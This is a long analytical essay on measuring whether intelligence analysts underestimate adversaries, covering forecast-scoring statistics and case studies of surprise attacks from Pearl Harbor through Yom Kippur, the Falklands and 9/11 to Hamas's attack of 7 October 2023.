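Under the Brier score, a forecast of 70 percent gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. An analyst gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. But the score also depends on how predictable the events are. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare forecasts of coin tosses with forecasts that the top card of a shuffled pack will be an ace. A forecaster who always gives the correct odds will average 0.25 on the coins and about 0.07 on the cards. Raw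 Brier scores are therefore not a fair way to rank a Korea desk against a Norway desk, because the events they forecast may not be equally predictable.

The Brier score also differs little between degrees of misplaced certainty. If an attack comes, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.98 and a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.90. Friedman and Zeckhauser offer an alternative, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. On that measure, where scores closer to zero are better, the two forecasts score −4.6 and −3.0, a much wider gap.

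To see where the errors come from, researchers can split the Brier score into three parts. They group the forecasts by level, and write n for the number of forecasts at a level, r for the share of those events that happened, and b for the share of all events that happened:

Brier score = b(1 − b) − (1/N) Σ n(r − b)² + (1/N) Σ n(f − r)²

The first part of the Brier score reflects how uncertain the events were. The second, discrimination, improves the score by lowering it when the analyst separates events that happened from those that didn't. The third raises the score when the analyst is poorly calibrated. For the analyst with 43 events, the score is 0.245 − 0.072 + 0.010 = 0.183.

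### Bias about threats and bias about confidence

An analyst can be overconfident or underconfident without underestimating threats on average. The table gives three possible sets of outcomes for the same 100 forecasts.

| Forecast | Judgements | Events, threat deflation | Events, overconfidence | Events, underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 | 10 (20 percent) | 10 (20 percent) | 1 (2 percent) |
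| 40 percent | 30 | 15 (50 percent) | 12 (40 percent) | 12 (40 percent) |
| 80 percent | 20 | 18 (90 percent) | 11 (55 percent) | 20 (100 percent) |
| Signed error | | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration part of Brier score | | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Confidence index | | +0.06 | +0.10 | −0.08 |

The calibration part is almost the same for threat deflation and underconfidence because squaring removes the direction of the errors. Researchers need the signed error and the frequencies at each level to tell them apart. They should also give the number of judgements at each level. For example, the 18 events out of 20 in the deflation column suggest that the forecast of 80 percent was too low, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that frequency, about 70 to 97 percent, includes the forecast.

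Mandel and Barnes used a confidence index, which takes r − f for forecasts below 50 percent and f − r for those above, then averages over all the judgements. A positive value means overconfidence. The analyst in the deflation column scores +0.06 because 80 of her 100 forecasts were below 50 percent, even though her forecasts of 80 percent were too cautious. If all 100 had been below 50 percent, the index would have equalled her signed error. This is a serious problem for research on surprise attacks, because analysts nearly always rate them as unlikely, and overconfidence and threat deflation then produce the same numbers. Only forecasts of threats the analysts thought likely, or of harmless events they thought unlikely, can distinguish the two.

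### Counts, ranges and dates

Capability estimates are often numbers, such as how many missiles a country will have in five years. The natural measure is the log ratio:

Log ratio = ln(actual / predicted)

If analysts predict 100 missiles and the country builds 200, the log ratio of the actual number to the predicted one is +0.69. If it builds 50, the log ratio is −0.69, and the two errors average zero. The percentage errors would be +100% and −50%, and their average of +25% would wrongly suggest an underestimate. Researchers can convert an average log ratio back into an ordinary ratio by taking its exponential, so an average of +0.22 means that the true number was typically a quarter above the prediction. The log ratio is undefined when either number is zero. Researchers have to report those cases separately, because a prediction of no missiles may be the worst underestimate in the records.

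Analysts may give a range instead, such as 80 to 120 bombers. Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true number. If analysts are 80 percent sure of each of 20 ranges, about 16 should contain the true number, with about two true numbers falling above their ranges and two below. Suppose eight fall above and one below. Coverage is then 55 percent, so the ranges were too narrow, and the misses are mostly underestimates. If misses were equally likely on both sides, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 25. Many old reports give a range without saying how sure the analysts were. Researchers can still compare the misses on each side of those ranges, but they cannot say what the coverage should have been.

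Forecasts of dates are harder to score because some of the events have not happened yet. Suppose analysts forecast that each of ten weapons programmes would take ten years. Researchers have followed eight of them for eight years and two for only five. Three of the eight have succeeded, after four, six and seven years. Scoring only these three would again select on the outcome, because a programme that takes ten years or longer cannot yet appear among the successes. The analysts would seem to have underestimated the engineers, since the three programmes succeeded on average more than four years earlier than forecast.

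Time-to-event methods, which statisticians developed largely for survival data, keep the unfinished programmes in the calculation. At each success, researchers divide the number of successes, d, by the number of programmes that they are still following and that have not yet succeeded, m:

Share still unfinished = product of (1 − d/m) over all successes so far

In the example, the estimated share of programmes that have not succeeded within seven years is 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 64 percent. The denominator falls from ten to seven because one programme has succeeded and researchers have no information on two others after the fifth year. They therefore estimate that 36 percent of programmes succeed within seven years, which is compatible with a typical duration of ten years.

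The check is simpler if the analysts gave probabilities for different dates. Suppose they put the chance of success at 15 percent within five years and 30 percent within eight. They would expect 2.7 successes so far among the ten programmes, and three have occurred. Cancelled programmes need separate treatment in either method, because a government that has given up is different from one that is making slow progress.

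### How many judgements a test needs

The number of judgements that a test needs depends on how large a bias it should detect. Researchers usually require that a test raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time and detect a real bias 80 percent of the time, which they call 80 percent power. If analysts forecast an attack with an average probability f and attacks really occur at a rate p, the signed error requires about this many independent judgements:

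N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (p − f)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit, shared between errors in both directions, and 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

| Average forecast | True rate | Judgements needed | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 1,540 | 31 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 280 | 28 |
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 56 | 11 |
| 30 percent | 40 percent | 190 | 75 |

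In each of the first two rows, analysts have put the danger at half its true level, and researchers need a sample with about 30 attacks to detect the underestimate. An exact test, which compares the number of attacks with the number the forecasts imply, would need roughly a quarter to a third fewer judgements in these rows. Even so, no country has suffered 30 surprise attacks, so researchers have to pool countries or study more common events.

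The workload of scoring past estimates need not be an obstacle. Abbot Smith, a US intelligence official, guessed in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of National Intelligence Estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people who each scored one judgement a day could keep up with judgements produced at that rate. Four people would have to work weekends, but five could manage in normal working hours.

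It is harder to find judgements that are independent. An analyst who thinks that a dictator is bluffing may repeat that view in ten reports, and if he is not bluffing she will be wrong ten times for one reason. Mandel and Barnes entered a judgement only once if it appeared again in the same material, but this does not help when different judgements rest on the same assumption. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation c, which is 0 if judgements about one adversary are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With k judgements per adversary, the effective sample is

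N / [1 + (k − 1)c]

Suppose researchers have ten judgements on each of 28 adversaries, 280 in all. If c, the correlation between judgements on the same adversary, is 0.3, the 280 judgements contain as much information as 76 independent ones. If c is 1, they contain as much as 28. Researchers can allow for this by drawing adversaries at random, each with all its judgements, when they estimate the margin of error. More reports on the Soviet Union will hardly help to show whether analysts underestimate adversaries in general, because they add no new adversaries.

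### Missing files and warnings that worked

Governments decide which reports to release and may release their successes sooner, which could greatly distort the measured error. Suppose a government has released 200 of the 300 judgements in a file. The released forecasts gave attacks an average probability of 10 percent, and attacks happened in 10 percent of those cases. If the other 100 forecasts also averaged 10 percent, the signed error for the whole file (the attack rate minus the average forecast) could be anywhere from −0.03, if none of those attacks happened, to +0.30, if all of them did.

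Researchers can narrow this range with an index of the whole file, which shows whether the missing reports concern particular years or countries. A rule that opens all files after thirty years biases the sample less than an official who picks them one by one. The best remedy is access to a government's internal records. Mandel and Barnes worked with internal versions of Canadian reports, but few governments have allowed such a study.

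Even when the files are complete, outcomes can be misleading because a warning may have prevented the attack it predicted. Researchers can record whether the government acted on each forecast before the outcome was known, then compare forecasts of the same level with and without a response. The comparison is imperfect because governments are more likely to act when a threat looks more serious in ways the forecast's number doesn't capture. Forecasts about distant countries are more reliable evidence. So are low forecasts, because they seldom prompt precautions, although attackers who switch targets because of precautions elsewhere can distort the results for these forecasts, as in the example of 1,000 crises.

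### Analysts who shade their estimates

A biased record may come from unbiased analysts if, as with missed attacks and false alarms, an error in one direction costs more than an equal error in the other. Economists call this asymmetric loss. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, described such costs with the function

L = [α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|ᵖ

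Here e is the actual value minus the forecast, and 1(e < 0) equals 1 when the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. An underestimate therefore has weight α and an overestimate has weight 1 − α, while the power p (unrelated to the attack rate above) sets how quickly the penalty grows with the size of the error. If α is 0.5, underestimates and overestimates of the same size have the same penalty.

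Suppose analysts think underestimating an enemy's missiles is four times as harmful as overestimating them, so that α is 0.8. If the harm grows in proportion to the error, they should report a number that they think has an 80 percent chance of being high enough. If their private beliefs are accurate, the true number should exceed the reported one in only one in five of their estimates, and the record would still show threat inflation.

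Whether forecasters appear rational can depend on how bad each kind of error is assumed to be for them. Elliott and colleagues examined 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, of whom 90 had predicted too little growth on average. When they assumed that errors in both directions were equally bad, a test at the 5 percent level rejected rationality for close to 30 percent of the forecasters. When they allowed one direction to be worse, the test rejected it for about 5 percent, as expected from chance alone, and the difference between the two directions only had to be modest. But each forecaster's record was short, and Elliott and colleagues warn that the second test would often have missed real irrationality.

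This explanation is too flexible, because some value of α will fit any average bias. If the true number of missiles exceeded the estimate in 15 of 20 cases, we can say that the analysts thought an overestimate three times as bad as an underestimate. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), the same economists showed how to infer α from the forecasts by assuming that the forecasters were rational. To test that assumption, researchers must look for patterns that no single value of α can explain. If analysts underestimated secretive states far more often than open ones, and missing a missile is equally serious in either, then the analysts failed to allow for the secrecy.

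Friedman and Zeckhauser note that, besides fearing blame for a missed attack, analysts responsible for strategic warning may overstate a danger to get policymakers' attention. Such exaggeration would hide a tendency to underestimate adversaries, so an underestimate in a file of warnings is harder to attribute to analysts' incentives than an exaggeration is, unless false alarms had recently damaged the agency's credibility.

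Agencies could reduce the problem by recording analysts' beliefs before anyone decides what to publish. The Canadian unit nearly did this. Its analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports and left them out of the finished ones, though managers reviewed the numbers too.

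## Case studies of surprise attacks

Investigators in official inquiries into surprise attacks gather the estimates officials had beforehand, question the people who wrote and read them, and trace how each judgement came about. They rarely score forecasts, but they can often see secret papers and summon witnesses, so they may explain one misjudgement better than any statistical study could. Each of the five attacks below led to at least one official inquiry. These cases include only attacks that happened, so any pattern among them may come from that selection.

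### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. American leaders already expected war. US codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic cipher, and observers had watched Japanese troopships heading south. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" saying it expected Japan to move within days against the Philippines, Thailand or the Malay Peninsula, or possibly Borneo. Japan attacked the first three almost at once. The Navy Department was right about Japan's intent and roughly right about the timing, but it did not list Pearl Harbor, the most damaging target.

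A former US Army intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that Americans assumed the Japanese were not strong or bold enough to attack the United States directly. But the Philippines were American territory and came first in the warning, so this assumption can't be the whole explanation.

American estimates of what Japan could do at Pearl Harbor varied. In March 1941 Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, who commanded army and navy aircraft in Hawaii, wrote that a surprise dawn raid from carriers was the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu. But the Navy had long believed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed about 75 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. In June the Navy warned that shallow harbours might not be safe, yet the fleet hung no torpedo nets. The Japanese had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving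 too deep.

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her 1962 history of the Pearl Harbor attack that American officials had plenty of clues to it but could not pick them out. She called the clues signals and the irrelevant or misleading information around them noise. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. The request now looks like preparation for a raid, but Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in Manila, Panama and several ports on the American mainland. By early December US naval intelligence had lost track of the main Japanese carriers, which were keeping radio silence. Carriers had dropped out of radio traffic before while they were in home waters, so analysts assumed they were there again.

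Nafrada and Caddell (2024), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, put more weight on prejudice. They argue that some US intelligence officers understood how dangerous Japan's forces were, but too few of them held senior posts in 1941 to challenge their colleagues' ethnocentric assumptions. Commanders on Oahu prepared for sabotage instead of a long-range strike, so the army parked its aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. If Nafrada and Caddell are right, prejudice led the same officers to underrate the Japanese navy and exaggerate the danger from Japanese residents of Hawaii.

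Noise can explain why analysts missed the attack, but not why they would underrate Japan rather than overrate it. Prejudice can explain that, and it also implies that Americans would underrate Japanese skill even where the evidence was clear. There is some evidence that they did, since many American airmen were surprised in December by the speed and agility of Japan's new Zero fighter, which reports from China had already described. But Martin and Bellinger had no trouble imagining a competent Japanese raid. Prejudice probably lowered some officers' estimates, but historians cannot tell from this one case whether unprejudiced officers would have read the same clues correctly.

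### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel's military intelligence directorate, headed by Eli Zeira, had rated the probability of war as low until the day before. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, traced this judgement to a belief that Israelis now call "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and disable the Israeli air force on the ground, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt did not have the aircraft, so analysts concluded that neither country would attack.

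The first part of the conception rested on good evidence. Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to President Anwar Sadat who secretly supplied Israel with information, had passed on documents showing that Egypt's leaders thought such weapons essential. But in October 1972 Sadat told his commanders that they would fight with what they had. He planned to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal, within range of Egypt's own anti-aircraft missiles, so he didn't need the bombers. Israeli analysts should have asked whether Egypt still thought it needed the weapons, but they kept checking whether it had acquired them.

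The directorate was largely right about the balance of power, since Egypt could not have defeated Israel outright, but it misjudged what Sadat wanted from a war. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, Egypt and Syria only had to show that they could still fight and avoid a catastrophic defeat. An Israeli analyst could therefore have counted Egypt's tanks and aircraft perfectly and still misjudged its intent.

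Israeli military intelligence saw most of the preparations. It knew that Egypt had massed troops along the Suez Canal and had detailed information about plans to cross, but it interpreted the activity as an exercise. It held to that view even when the Soviet Union began to fly out the families of its advisers. Its director, Eli Zeira, had promised the government at least a day's warning. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant, gave a clear warning early on 6 October 1973, about ten hours before the attack, but he expected it at sunset, some four hours after it began.

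Israel also underestimated how well its enemies would fight. Haleigh Bartos and John Chin, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that Arab armies had performed poorly before, so Israel assumed it could block any assault. In the first days of the war, Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with portable missiles. Israeli intelligence knew Egypt had these weapons but did not foresee how effectively its soldiers would use them.

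In 1977, Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, drew a general argument from the war. The riskier an operation looks, the less likely the defender is to expect it and prepare for it, which makes it less risky. Attackers who understand this will sometimes choose plans that a sensible analyst would dismiss. But many governments consider reckless plans and then drop them, so an analyst who dismissed all such plans would usually be right. Handel's paradox may explain why surprise attacks look reckless, but analysts can't use it to identify which reckless plans an adversary will carry out.

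### The Falkland Islands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), known as the Franks report, is unusually useful because the committee saw a nearly complete file. It had every assessment of Argentina and the islands since 1965 by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where intelligence agency heads and senior officials agree on Britain's intelligence assessments. It also had every intelligence report on the islands from the start of 1981 until the invasion.

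The misjudgements in this file concerned Argentina's intent and timing. Nobody in it seriously underestimated Argentina's capability. Two British ministers told colleagues in 1966 that Argentina could easily occupy the Falkland Islands, and successive governments chose not to station enough troops there to stop a full-scale invasion. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) made its last full assessment in July 1981. It thought that Argentina would begin with diplomatic and economic pressure, such as cutting the islands' air service, and might then occupy an uninhabited island. But the JIC also saw a high risk that Argentina would use force, perhaps suddenly, if it gave up hope of gaining sovereignty peacefully. In that case, a full-scale invasion "could not be discounted".

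By early 1982 Foreign Office officials expected a confrontation, but not before the second half of the year, and only after negotiations had broken down and Argentina had tried other forms of pressure. They had evidence for this, because Argentina wanted a settlement by January 1983, the 150th anniversary of British rule in the Falklands. Argentina had also threatened Britain repeatedly over the years without starting a serious confrontation. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that officials had given too much weight to this history and too little to Argentina's timetable, and had wrongly expected the dispute to escalate in orderly steps.

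The JIC's staff kept relying on the July assessment. They considered updating it in November, December and January, but each time decided that nothing important had changed. The JIC's Latin America group met 18 times between July and March without discussing the Falklands. In October the JIC asked for more intelligence on Argentine intentions, but the agencies received no extra resources to collect it. In March officials began a new assessment for a planned ministerial meeting, but the meeting never took place and they did not finish the assessment. On 31 March, two days before the invasion, the JIC hurriedly produced a paper on a dispute over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island. In that paper, the JIC judged that Argentina did not want to be the first to use force.

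One piece of intelligence from the previous week seems to count against the JIC's view. A catalogue entry in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation describes an intercepted order, reported to the JIC on 24 March, for Argentine ships to stop HMS Endurance if it removed the workers. The order applied only if the British acted first, so at the time it could also have supported the JIC's view, although it looks like an obvious signal with hindsight.

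The committee concluded that the invasion "could not have been foreseen", mainly because Argentina's leaders decided on it so late. They probably gave the order on 31 March or 1 April. Brian Tovey's *GCHQ London signal to GCHQ Cheltenham* (1982), which summarised a JIC meeting held four days after the invasion, dates the decision to 28 March at the earliest. The late decision explains why no spy could have reported it in mid-March, but not why analysts thought an invasion so unlikely. They could have put the chance of one that spring at, say, 20 percent before anyone in Buenos Aires had decided on it.

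The July assessment came close to such a forecast, but "could not be discounted" is too vague to score. Margaret Thatcher had noticed this problem in February 1980, when she became the first prime minister to attend a JIC meeting. *Margaret Thatcher and the Joint Intelligence Committee* (2012) reports that she asked the committee to state its key judgements in plain, eye-catching sentences, and warns that this could make fragmentary intelligence seem more definite than it was. Numerical probabilities would have met both concerns, since an analyst can state a 20 percent chance plainly without claiming to be sure.

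A self-defeating warning, one that prompts action that prevents the attack, is hard to recognise. During an earlier scare, in November 1977, a Labour government secretly sent warships to the South Atlantic, and no attack followed. Some people later suggested that the ships had deterred one, but the Franks committee's findings rebut this claim, according to a summary of its report in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive (1983). Argentina did not know about the ships, so they could not have deterred it, and the warnings of 1977 were probably either false alarms or premature.

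### The Nicoll report

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) discussed a study of its own past failures on 4 March 1982, 29 days before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Its author was Douglas Nicoll, a former deputy director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The historian Michael Goodman writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* that Nicoll began the work in 1980. Nicoll wrote seven case studies of foreign aggression and assessed how well British intelligence had predicted and followed each one. His obituary in The Independent, *Douglas Nicoll*, mentions two of them, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

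Goodman presents the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 as the kind of failure that led to the study. The JIC had watched Soviet and allied troops gather around the country, whose government was introducing liberal reforms. It thought an invasion unlikely because the reaction abroad would be so damaging, and it saw the exercises as a way to put pressure on the reformers. A quarter of a million troops then crossed the border. A later Ministry of Defence study concluded that the military evidence alone would have suggested more than an exercise. Analysts had discounted it because of their beliefs about Soviet intentions, much as Israeli analysts discounted evidence of an attack in 1973 because of their beliefs about Arab intentions.

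Two of the six pitfalls Nicoll identified concern how analysts imagine an adversary's reasoning. Mirror imaging is expecting an adversary to act as Britain would. Transferred judgement, as he called it, is assuming that an adversary would agree with Britain about the military balance and so about his chances of winning. These errors can occur separately. In 1973 Sadat largely agreed with the Israelis that he could not defeat their army, but he was willing to fight anyway.

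He called the third pitfall perseveration. People who first learn a telephone number or the spelling of a name incorrectly find it hard to learn it correctly later, and the JIC similarly tended to make up its mind early in a crisis and keep to that view when later evidence contradicted it. According to The Independent, the committee therefore changed its mind only when the military evidence was very strong, and by then it could miss the last signs of an attack.

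The fourth pitfall was forgetting that war is a deliberate act. Nicoll thought that wars start because somebody decides to start them, not because countries slide into them. An analyst who thinks of a crisis as rising tension may overlook evidence that a government has decided to start a war and is preparing for it. The remaining pitfalls were thin coverage of countries with a low intelligence priority, and deception by the attacker.

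Of the six, only deception usually favours underestimation before an attack. Perseveration, mirror imaging and thin coverage can each cause errors in either direction. Nicoll's list therefore explains how the JIC could misjudge adversaries, but does not imply that it usually underestimated them. His choice of cases could not have settled the question either. If the JIC also clung to its first view in crises that ended peacefully, this habit would have looked like good judgement, and nobody would have commissioned a study of it.

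The Falklands invasion accidentally tested Nicoll's conclusions. The reuse of the July 1981 assessment looks like perseveration, and the belief that Argentina would escalate in an orderly way looks like mirror imaging. Intelligence coverage was also thin, because the Falklands were a fairly low priority and Britain had no satellite photographs of Argentine forces. The Independent treats the invasion as proof that Nicoll was right and claims that the JIC should have foreseen the war, although the Franks committee denied this. The invasion does support Nicoll, but it was an easy test, because it is hard to think of an intelligence failure that would not fit at least one of his six pitfalls. The test would have been harder if the JIC had asked him in March 1982 which of its current assessments were most likely to be wrong.

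The minutes of the March meeting (Joint Intelligence Committee, 1982, in the same archive) record that the committee was "alert to the lessons to be learnt". But it rejected Nicoll's recommendation to hire more staff to assess threats. After the invasion Thatcher, who thought his report was excellent, asked for Nicoll to examine the JIC's performance before the war. The committee agreed, though Tovey warned that repeated investigations were insulting and would damage morale. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the war led the JIC to create a senior post for early warning. In 1983 the person in that post helped to discover that the Soviet Union had overreacted to Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The danger in that case came from a Soviet government that may have exaggerated the threat from NATO.

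### 11 September 2001

In 2001 American intelligence agencies were right about al-Qaeda's intent. The CIA saw a large rise in threat reports that summer and was convinced that a big attack was coming. But it had no firm information about the timing, method or target, a writer in The Cipher Brief recalls. On 6 August it gave President George W. Bush a paper titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The 9/11 Commission later found that most of the threat reports had pointed to attacks overseas.

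Officials were less accurate about what al-Qaeda could do. The commission noted that before September 2001 the group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, including those who died in the bombings of two US embassies and a warship. Officials who judged al-Qaeda by this record could reasonably expect another truck bomb. In one morning, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. They didn't need advanced weapons, so an estimate based on al-Qaeda's arms and equipment would have missed the danger. Officials had misjudged how much damage a small, well-organised group could do with hijacked airliners.

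Different agencies held evidence that might have helped. An FBI agent in Phoenix had warned in July that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at one such school. The CIA had known for more than a year that two future hijackers were linked to al-Qaeda, but did not put them on a watch list until late August. No analyst reviewed all this evidence together and judged it harmless. The US intelligence agencies had not produced a National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism since 1997. Much of the failure was therefore that nobody made a judgement, which cannot be scored as an underestimate.

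The commission thought the most important failure was one of imagination. It pointed out that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. This criticism is fair, because intelligence reports had already raised the idea. But investigators knew which scenario to look for, while analysts in 2001 would have had to choose it from many others, including attacks with poisons, ships and stolen nuclear material.

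### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Within weeks, Bartos and Chin argued that Israel had misjudged Hamas's capabilities and intentions and the strength of its own defences. The Israeli military reached much the same conclusion in its own inquiries, which it summarised publicly in February 2025. It had believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred governing Gaza to fighting a full-scale war. It had also expected a ground attack to cross the border at no more than eight places, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

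There was some evidence for the belief that Hamas was deterred. Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, most recently in May 2023. It also received money from Qatar, with Israel's consent, and seemed to have something to lose from a war. But Hamas may have encouraged this belief on purpose. Bartos and Chin cite an Israeli source who said that Hamas publicly acted as if it did not want a confrontation while it prepared for one. They also cite reports that a small group of planners talked for two years over wired telephones in the tunnels under Gaza, where Israel could not easily listen.

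The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas attack plan, code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, and that Hamas largely followed it. In July 2023 an analyst in the military's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed her scenario as imaginary. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, admitted in its own inquiry, published in March 2025, that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a threat to prepare for.

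Israeli officers dismissed Hamas's attack plan, which was evidence of intent, as an aspiration because they thought Hamas was unable to carry it out. In Czechoslovakia and the Yom Kippur War, analysts had instead dismissed evidence of military preparations because of their beliefs about intent. A low estimate of either capability or intent can therefore lower the estimate of the other, and an inquiry that scores the two separately may count one mistaken belief twice.

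False alarms may have contributed. Israeli press reports claim that Hamas planned to attack on the eve of Passover in April 2023 but called it off after noticing changes in Israeli deployments, and that Israel then recorded a false alarm. If so, the warning was self-defeating. But the evidence is uncertain. An Israeli official who presented the 2025 inquiries said that Hamas had come close to attacking on three earlier occasions and that nobody knew why it had waited.

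Israel had taken precautions against this kind of failure. After the 1973 war, its military intelligence directorate set up a devil's advocate unit, whose officers argue against the prevailing view. US agencies also experimented with devil's advocacy after that war (James Marchio in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, 2023). According to Israeli television, the head of the Israeli unit warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon seek a confrontation. The warnings had little effect. Commanders know that a devil's advocate must disagree whether or not he has new evidence, so his warning may not change their opinion much.

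During the night before Hamas's October 2023 attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that many Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Similar activations had occurred during earlier exercises. Senior officers discussed the new activations but did not reinforce the border, partly because they feared Hamas would notice. In November 2025 a panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, finished reviewing the military's inquiries into the attack. It judged several of them inadequate and found that intelligence officers had failed to give warning despite having exceptionally good information. A lack of evidence is therefore a poor explanation for the failure. The panel and the inquiries mostly examined the armed forces, so they are better evidence of what officers believed than of what political leaders believed or told officers to ignore.

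### The five cases compared

The table separates the errors in each case. It describes the prevailing official view before the attack, although in every case some people disagreed.

| Attack | Capability | Intent | Timing | Target or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Partly underestimated, especially torpedo attacks in shallow water | Right that Japan would go to war | Roughly right | Wrong; attacks expected in South-East Asia |
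| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Numbers about right; fighting skill underestimated | Wrong; Egypt thought unwilling to fight without long-range aircraft | Wrong until about ten hours before | Crossing plans largely known |
| Falklands, 1982 | Right | Partly wrong; force thought to be a last resort | Wrong; no action expected before the second half of the year | Wrong; economic and diplomatic pressure expected first |
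| 11 September 2001 | Underestimated | Right | Attack expected soon, but no date known | Wrong; most reports pointed overseas, and few officials considered aircraft as weapons |
| Hamas attack, 2023 | Greatly underestimated | Wrong; Hamas thought deterred | Wrong; no large attack expected | Plan known but not believed |

Officials underestimated some aspect of the attacker's capability in four of the five cases, and at least partly misjudged intent in three. The two errors don't always occur together. Before the Falklands invasion, British officials had no doubt that Argentina could take the islands, and before 11 September, American officials had little doubt that al-Qaeda wanted to kill Americans. "Underestimating the adversary" therefore describes all five failures only if it covers misjudging intent as well as capability.

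Case studies can establish how a particular mistake arose. The Franks committee used dated papers to show that officials kept deciding not to revise an old assessment, and the Agranat Commission traced a wrong forecast to a belief about aircraft. Case studies can also rule out explanations. For example, contempt for Argentina's armed forces cannot explain the Falklands failure, because the files contain the opposite view.

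Case studies of surprise attacks cannot establish how often experts underestimate adversaries, because a list of attacks leaves out false alarms and correct forecasts of peace. A summary of Goodman (2021), in *The Joint Intelligence Committee and Reading the Russian Mindset*, reports his remark that failures are easy to see while successes are harder to recognise.

In December 1951 the JIC reviewed its own assessments of communist intentions since January 1947. Engelsberg Ideas reports that it found 33 that were correct or not yet proved wrong, and only three that were wrong. The summary of Goodman's talk gives slightly different figures, about 30 correct out of 33. On either count the JIC had been wrong less than a tenth of the time, though it was judging its own work and counted forecasts that events might still disprove as successes. One of the three errors was its judgement, a few weeks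 before Chinese troops attacked UN forces in Korea, that China would not enter the war. The reviewers blamed poor intelligence on China and a failure to understand its leaders. A historian who studied only that error could have reached the same explanation, but would not have known about the 33 assessments that had not been proved wrong.

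## Comparisons with correct warnings and exaggerated threats

The habits that Nicoll found in the JIC's failures, such as clinging to a first view, may have been just as common in its successes. If officials ignored early warnings before nine out of ten surprise attacks, but also before nine out of ten attacks that their government responded to in time, this habit cannot explain the surprises. Investigators also need to study false alarms to see what harm a habit of assuming the worst would do.

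Few scholars have made such comparisons. In *ISSF Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), Robert Jervis admitted that he had urged others to study successes as well as failures but had not done so himself.

A comparison of a few cases chosen by the author is still weak evidence. Any two crises differ in dozens of ways, and the author usually knows how each one ended before choosing it. Even if a theory sorts three pairs of cases correctly, random guessing would do the same one time in eight. Some obvious pairs are also unsuitable. Israel was surprised in 1973 and won quickly in 1967, but it struck first in 1967, so nobody found out whether Egypt would have attacked.

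### Precise warnings

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, made one of the first systematic comparisons in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had learned of Japan's plans and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them. He then examined nine shorter case studies, from the outbreak of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and three terrorist cases. He concluded that governments stop attacks when they have precise tactical warning and leaders willing to listen.

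If Dahl is right, a government can be surprised without misjudging its adversary. Before al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, officials understood the group's hostile intent but lacked a specific warning. Underestimation may still matter to Dahl's second condition, because a commander who thinks an enemy incapable of an attack is less likely to listen to warnings of one. Researchers would need to measure this willingness to listen before the attack, because if they infer it from what leaders did, almost any outcome would fit the theory.

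Herman Reinhold, reviewing Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* for Air University Press, thought the nine shorter cases were too cursory to add much. He also objected that Dahl looked at events only from the American side, even for the Yom Kippur War. Jamie Sculerati, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, pointed out that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers need evidence that will stand up in court. Some of the differences Dahl found between military and terrorist attacks may therefore reflect who received the warnings.

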